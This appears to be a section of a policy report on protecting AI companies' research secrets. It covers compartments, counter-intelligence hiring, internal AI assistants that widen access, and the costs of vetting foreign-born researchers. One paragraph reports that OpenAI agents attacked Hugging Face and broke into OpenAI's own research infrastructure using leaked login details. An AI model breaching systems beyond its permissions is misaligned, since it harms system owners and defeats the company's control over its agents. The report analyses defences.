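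The tents apparently covered only part of OpenAI's work. Access elsewhere in the company was much wider, according to the Reuters report of November 2026 carried by NDTV. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and anyone who could open it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a messaging service.

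Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices gave this account, which the company partly disputes. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain critical details of its models. One of the five agreed that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. If both accounts are right, OpenAI is roughly at RAND's third level for a few projects and closer to the first for much of its ordinary code. That may be a sensible use of limited effort, provided that nobody leaves a valuable method in the less protected code.

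Chat channels are an obvious place for secrets to spread beyond the people meant to know them. In late October 2026 the security firm Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic account records. Researchers who need a quick answer will often ask in a channel, so a company that restricts access to its repositories but leaves its channels open will do little to limit who learns each secret.

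Thibault Sottiaux, the senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, now leads an effort to secure the company's internal systems, and in August he moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. On 3 November the company announced its "next internal security sprint", in which Cathedral's researchers will test its defences, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. These engineers and testers can fix software and close unnecessary access, which would make compartments more effective, but they cannot tell whether a researcher inside a compartment is working for someone else.

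### Hiring people who know how spies work

AI companies have been recruiting former intelligence officers partly for that purpose. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI is looking for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills, and Anthropic wants an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. Anthropic has added a former deputy director of the CIA and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency to its council of national security advisers. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management firm, said there are not enough experienced people to meet the demand.

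The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, has set up an "Intelligence Fusion Centre". It is advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counter-intelligence experience, whose job would include finding insider threats.

Compartments make such specialists' work manageable. One investigator can get to know 20 people, notice that one seems frightened after a trip home, and offer help, but could not do this for thousands. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer, advises executives about seemingly chance meetings at gyms and coffee shops, which may be a spy's first approach. Researchers in a sensitive compartment could use the same advice.

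Executives may be the hardest to protect, because they know something about many compartments and outrank the staff who are supposed to monitor them. Aernout Reijmer, who was ASML's security chief until September 2025, estimated that 90 per cent of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security specialists, said that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do. A strict scheme for researchers would leave a large gap if the executives who approve it do not follow it.

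These job advertisements and appointments show what companies are worried about, but not whether the new staff have caught anyone. An advisory council may have little influence over who can open a file.

### AI assistants that can read everything

Until recently, employees did not necessarily know the secrets they had permission to read. The density and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may have put off some would-be thieves, according to Reuters, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. An employee no longer needs to know which file contains a method or what another team calls it, because she can ask an AI assistant to find it.

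An internal assistant that can search a company's whole codebase has wider access than any individual who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it could reveal a compartment's contents to someone outside it, even by accident, for example by suggesting code that another team keeps secret. If 20 people belong to ALPINE but 2,000 employees can question an assistant that reads ALPINE's files, up to 2,000 people could learn its secrets, and the calculation above would be far too optimistic.

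Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, used such a tool. According to a court filing described by Reuters, he used it to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The alleged searches were about travel and meetings, so they are not evidence that anyone has obtained a training method this way. But an assistant that answers questions about executives' plans could also answer questions about a training method if it had access to the relevant files.

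A company can reduce the danger by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. When Dr. Chen asks a question, the assistant would then search SUMMIT's files but not ALPINE's. This does not work if the company has trained the assistant on ALPINE's code, because it may have learned the method and could reproduce it without opening a file. At ISL2, RAND therefore wants companies to review any use of secret documents for training and to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. At ISL4, it also rules out coding assistants that send material to an outside supplier.

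Giving each compartment its own assistant would be safer but less useful, since engineers often want help with code they don't know. One advantage of assistants over human colleagues is that the company can record every question. Asking a colleague about another team's recipe over lunch leaves no record, but if an engineer repeatedly asked an assistant about work unrelated to her job, investigators would have a lead.

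Some AI agents can also act without waiting for a question. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They combined several weaknesses, including login details that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Vetting doesn't help here, because an agent has no debts, relatives or travel history to check. The company can only limit the agent's access and monitor what it does.

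OpenAI also uses AI models to look for such weaknesses, including accounts that have more access than they should and systems that are connected unintentionally. This could help keep compartments intact, since people who change teams tend to keep their old access unless someone removes it. But the models' findings add up to a list of ways into every compartment, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

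## What vetting costs in researchers and trust

A company that vets its researchers has to wait for the results, and it may lose people who fail, resent the questions or never apply. The loss could be large because so many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Vetting also depends on researchers' trust, since a researcher who fears the security office is unlikely to tell it that someone has approached her for secrets.

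### How many researchers come from abroad

The widely quoted figure that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in America were born or educated abroad comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made three lists of authors with American affiliations, ranking them on their AI papers from 2010 to 2021 by number of papers, by citations and by a measure that combines the two. The top 100 on each list came to 217 different people, of whom 50 (23 per cent) came from China and 14 from India.

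These 217 people are a poor guide to the staff of a frontier company. About 74 per cent worked at universities when they published the papers, and by 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. CSET also counted people who had taken any degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Oxford could be in the 70 per cent. CSET made no claims about the immigration status of the 217.

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, used a measure that captures younger researchers. It sorted authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by the country of their first degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats these authors as roughly the top fifth of the field. The Carnegie Endowment has continued the series in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, using a sample of more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference.

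| Group working in the United States | First degree from China | First degree from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors, 2019 | 27% | 31% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 38% | About 37% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025, Carnegie's sample | About 42% | 34% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025, The Economist's sample | About 35% | About 35% |

The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the 38 per cent Chinese share for 2022 comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo put the combined Chinese and American share at 75 per cent that year, which leaves about 37 per cent for the Americans. Carnegie reports that the Chinese share had risen four percentage points by 2025, and Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the American share from the same data.

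The Economist drew a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference and found a lower Chinese share than Carnegie did. Carnegie's sample is larger, but it depends on authors keeping detailed online profiles, which may explain part of the difference.

Figures for individual companies vary even more. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Its count included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers could be quite different. A leaked list of the researchers in Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as coming from China.

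AI Frontiers warns that background checks might be impossible to complete for many of the people a secret government AI project would want to hire, because nearly half of top researchers are originally from China. But that share is close to MacroPolo's 2022 figure for researchers worldwide, and the share among those working in America was lower. A first degree from Beijing also doesn't establish citizenship, since its holder may have since become an American.

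In a company with 3,000 researchers, 15 per cent would be 450 people with a Chinese education, and 42 per cent would be 1,260. Questions about foreign relatives and contacts would affect many others. Citizenship matters most for a clearance, because normally only American citizens can hold one, but the frontier companies do not publish how many of their researchers are citizens.

### Waiting times and refusals

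Government vetting is slow even for citizens. The 57-day average given earlier for high-risk federal posts covers only the investigation. In early 2025 a full Top Secret case took about eight months on average. Vetting is likely to take longer than average for people with foreign relatives, foreign degrees and years of residence abroad, and AI companies employ a lot of them.

Suppose a company has 3,000 researchers and replaces 15 per cent of them each year, as in the earlier example of departures. If new researchers can do no useful work until the government clears them, the company loses working time each year equal to the number of new researchers, 450, multiplied by their average wait.

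| Who needs vetting | New people each year | Loss with a 57-day wait | Loss with a 240-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 researchers | 450 | 70 researcher-years (2.3%) | 296 researcher-years (9.9%) |
| 200 researchers in sensitive roles | 30 | 5 researcher-years (0.2%) | 20 researcher-years (0.7%) |

These are upper limits, because people can usually do less sensitive work while they wait. But the limit for the longer wait, applied to the whole staff, is close to the 10 per cent slowdown Aschenbrenner was willing to accept for all security measures together. The company would also have to clear its existing staff when the scheme began. It would probably let them keep working in the meantime, so the people who already know the most would be affected last.

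Few applicants are formally refused a clearance. There appears to be no recent figure for the whole government, but the denial rates that intelligence agencies reported to Congress in the early 2010s were mostly below 10 per cent. If the denial rate were 5 per cent, a company that sought clearances for 200 people would lose ten of them from sensitive work.

That rate would be misleading for an AI company. It covers only citizens whom an employer had chosen to sponsor, and it leaves out people who withdrew or never applied. A company that required clearances would lose all its non-citizens' work on the protected secrets, even if no one was formally denied.

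### The China Initiative

From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to investigate economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It is the best-studied recent example of how scientists react when the government treats foreign ties as a threat. According to Military Times, in about 30 per cent of the initiative's 77 cases, the department accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist.

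Many of the cases collapsed, but a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese origin. He had lied to investigators about taking part in a Chinese talent programme.

Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Military Times that investigators had relied on proxies such as co-authorship and nationality. They sometimes took a joint paper as proof that two scientists had worked together directly or shared data, and they mistook old affiliations for current ones.

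In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. They also traced affiliations on published papers and found that more scientists of Chinese origin were leaving American institutions after 2018 than before.

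The survey shows widespread fear, but it has no comparable answers from before the Initiative began. Scientists who felt strongly may also have been more likely to reply, and thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving. The increase in departures overlapped with the pandemic, visa restrictions and better opportunities in China, so the Initiative cannot account for all of it.

A study of another crackdown comes closer to measuring the effect of vetting. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began asking universities about scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. Most inquiries did not lead to criminal charges, though some scientists lost their jobs. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became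 less productive after the investigations began, compared with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a survey of how researchers feel. But the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries, and the result combines the effect of the investigations with the effect of losing useful collaborators.

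Both studies cover academics doing open research, many of whom had not expected their foreign ties to become a security matter. A researcher at a frontier company has already agreed to keep secrets, earns far more, and could learn about the vetting before she accepts the job. For an honest person, the worst result of a background check is usually losing access, whereas a prosecution can lead to prison. The effects on AI companies could therefore be smaller, but they could be larger for staff who joined before the vetting began and might see it as an accusation.

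### Qian Xuesen

Critics of strict vetting often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who went from China to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on missiles during and after the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no conclusive evidence that he had been a member.

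Qian then tried to leave for China. American officials detained him and kept him in the country for five years, partly because of what he knew. In 1955 they let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China, and he went on to lead the early development of China's missiles.

The five-year wait gave Qian's knowledge of particular American projects time to go out of date, much as paid leave does for an AI researcher's knowledge of a training recipe. But he could still organise a research programme and train engineers, which was probably what China needed most. A researcher who loses her access to secrets after ten years at a frontier company would have similar skills to offer.

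But Qian's case is famous because it ended so badly. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his clearance in 1954 and stayed in the United States. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and technical help in the late 1950s, so China might have built its own missiles without Qian, though perhaps later. And the American government did far more to Qian than withdraw his clearance, whereas a researcher who fails a company's vetting today can usually find another job in the same city.

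Qian's case shows that a mistaken decision about one very capable person can do more damage than a spy. But we can't infer from one case how often vetting leads to such mistakes, or how many of the people it turns away would go to work for a hostile state.

### The theft of the clearance files

Applicants also have to trust whoever keeps their answers. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen the 22 million clearance files that Aschenbrenner mentions. The files covered applicants and many of their spouses and partners, and included millions of fingerprints. American officials blamed China. Victims cannot protect themselves by changing their fingerprints or family, as they could with a stolen password.

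Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI research group Palisade Research, said in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the theft endangered even people whose files were not in the database. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, and some of its officers worked abroad under cover as State Department diplomats. China could identify likely CIA officers by looking for diplomats who had no file in the database, and the United States had to withdraw some officers. Ladish's account is unofficial, but the reasoning is sound.

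Files on vetted AI researchers would be a similar target, and the fewer people a scheme covered, the more each name would reveal. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only the decision and destroying the answers behind it, though it would then have less to compare with later checks. It could also leave the files with the government, as Just Security suggests for sensitive information. The company would then not have to protect them, but the hackers in 2015 stole their files from a government database.

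### Who is leaving, and who no longer comes

In 2026, headhunters reported more moves from American AI companies to China. VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*, citing the Financial Times, reports that three recruitment firms had helped more than 30 researchers move there in 12 months, up from a handful the year before. Zhou Hao left Google DeepMind for Alibaba, and Roger Jiang left OpenAI and founded a robotics company in Shenzhen.

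The Beijing headhunter Allen Sun booked a trip to California soon after Meta announced in April that it would lay off 10 per cent of its staff. Some of his clients let him match or beat Silicon Valley salaries, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. Zhang Kai, who left a professorship at Yale for a Chinese university, told the reporters that "invisible restrictions exist" for Chinese researchers in America. Zhang studies the structure of cells, and other reports of departing scientists also mix AI with unrelated fields. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), for example, includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of an app for identifying plants.

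The recruiters' count of thirty people is equal to about 2 per cent of the roughly 1,500 researchers with Chinese first degrees in Carnegie's American sample, which covers only 40 per cent of the conference's authors. The count leaves out people who moved without the recruiters' help, but it does not suggest a mass departure. In Sheehan and Zhuang's study of 100 leading Chinese researchers, 13 left, and only ten of those went to Chinese institutions.

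Of those ten, two founded start-ups, two took leading jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A vetting scheme could therefore strengthen a competitor even if it drove away very few people.

The larger change is among researchers who never come to the United States. Carnegie found that 69 per cent of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022. According to VietNamNet, an official at Tsinghua University said that about 20 per cent of its engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from half before the pandemic. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers,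 while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants.

America still attracts far more people than it loses. For every researcher in Carnegie's sample who earned a first degree in America and works in China, 30 earned theirs in China and work in America, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio counts everyone who has ever moved, including people who arrived 20 years ago, so it would fall slowly if new arrivals stopped.

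None of these figures isolates the effect of vetting. Researchers and recruiters mention pay, family, visas and better jobs in China, and few American AI companies had strict vetting that could have driven people away. The Economist does give some examples of harm from suspicion itself. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. At American AI meetings, some Chinese researchers feel they have to explain that they are not spies.

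### How a scheme could cost less

Supporters of vetting reply that most of these problems come from vetting too many people. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a start-up. Sella Nevo replied that the strictest measures would affect only small groups, because most work at an AI company does not require reading the full weights of its best model. For algorithmic secrets, that argument holds only if the company limits which researchers know which secrets.

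Vetting fewer people does less harm overall, but vetting those few may still do more harm than good. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that vetting halves the yearly chance of betrayal for each of 200 people, which prevents one betrayal every five years on average. If 84 of the 200 have Chinese degrees and vetting causes 5 per cent of them to leave each year, the company loses about four people a year. If one in ten of those joins a Chinese competitor and takes the secret with them, vetting causes about two leaks every five years, twice as many as it prevents.

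Vetting 20 people instead of 200 cuts both numbers by a factor of ten, so the scheme still does more harm than good. It breaks even only if the share of them who leave because of it falls to about 2.4 per cent a year. How the company treats the people it vets therefore matters as much as how many it vets.

The graded-screening proposal judges contacts and conduct instead of nationality, which should help, because a Chinese researcher with nothing unusual in her record could expect to keep her job. But any check for something as rare as spying will flag many loyal people, so she also needs a way to challenge a mistaken flag. Government contractors who face losing a clearance receive written reasons and can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. A company could offer something similar, with someone outside the security team making the final decision. It could also promise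 that no researcher will lose her job for reporting a threat to her family, which would remove one reason to hide it.

Clear rules may also deter fewer people than sudden bans. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how talk of banning Chinese students and long delays in renewing visas left researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees and stay to work. Anthropic's foreign employees had a similar experience in June 2026, when a government letter cut off their access to two models overnight. A researcher who knows the rules before she accepts a job can decide whether to live with them. It is reasonable to expect this difference, but nobody appears to have compared how researchers respond to clear rules and to sudden bans.

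Security officials have reason to keep some of the rules secret, because a spy could use a published list of warning signs to avoid showing them. When the Pentagon announced plans to use software to screen the academics it funds, Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum complained that it had not said what data the software would collect. The Pentagon told Military Times that it does not disclose its criteria or how it weighs them. A company could keep the weighting secret and still tell its researchers what it will ask, who will read the answers, how long it will keep them and how to appeal.
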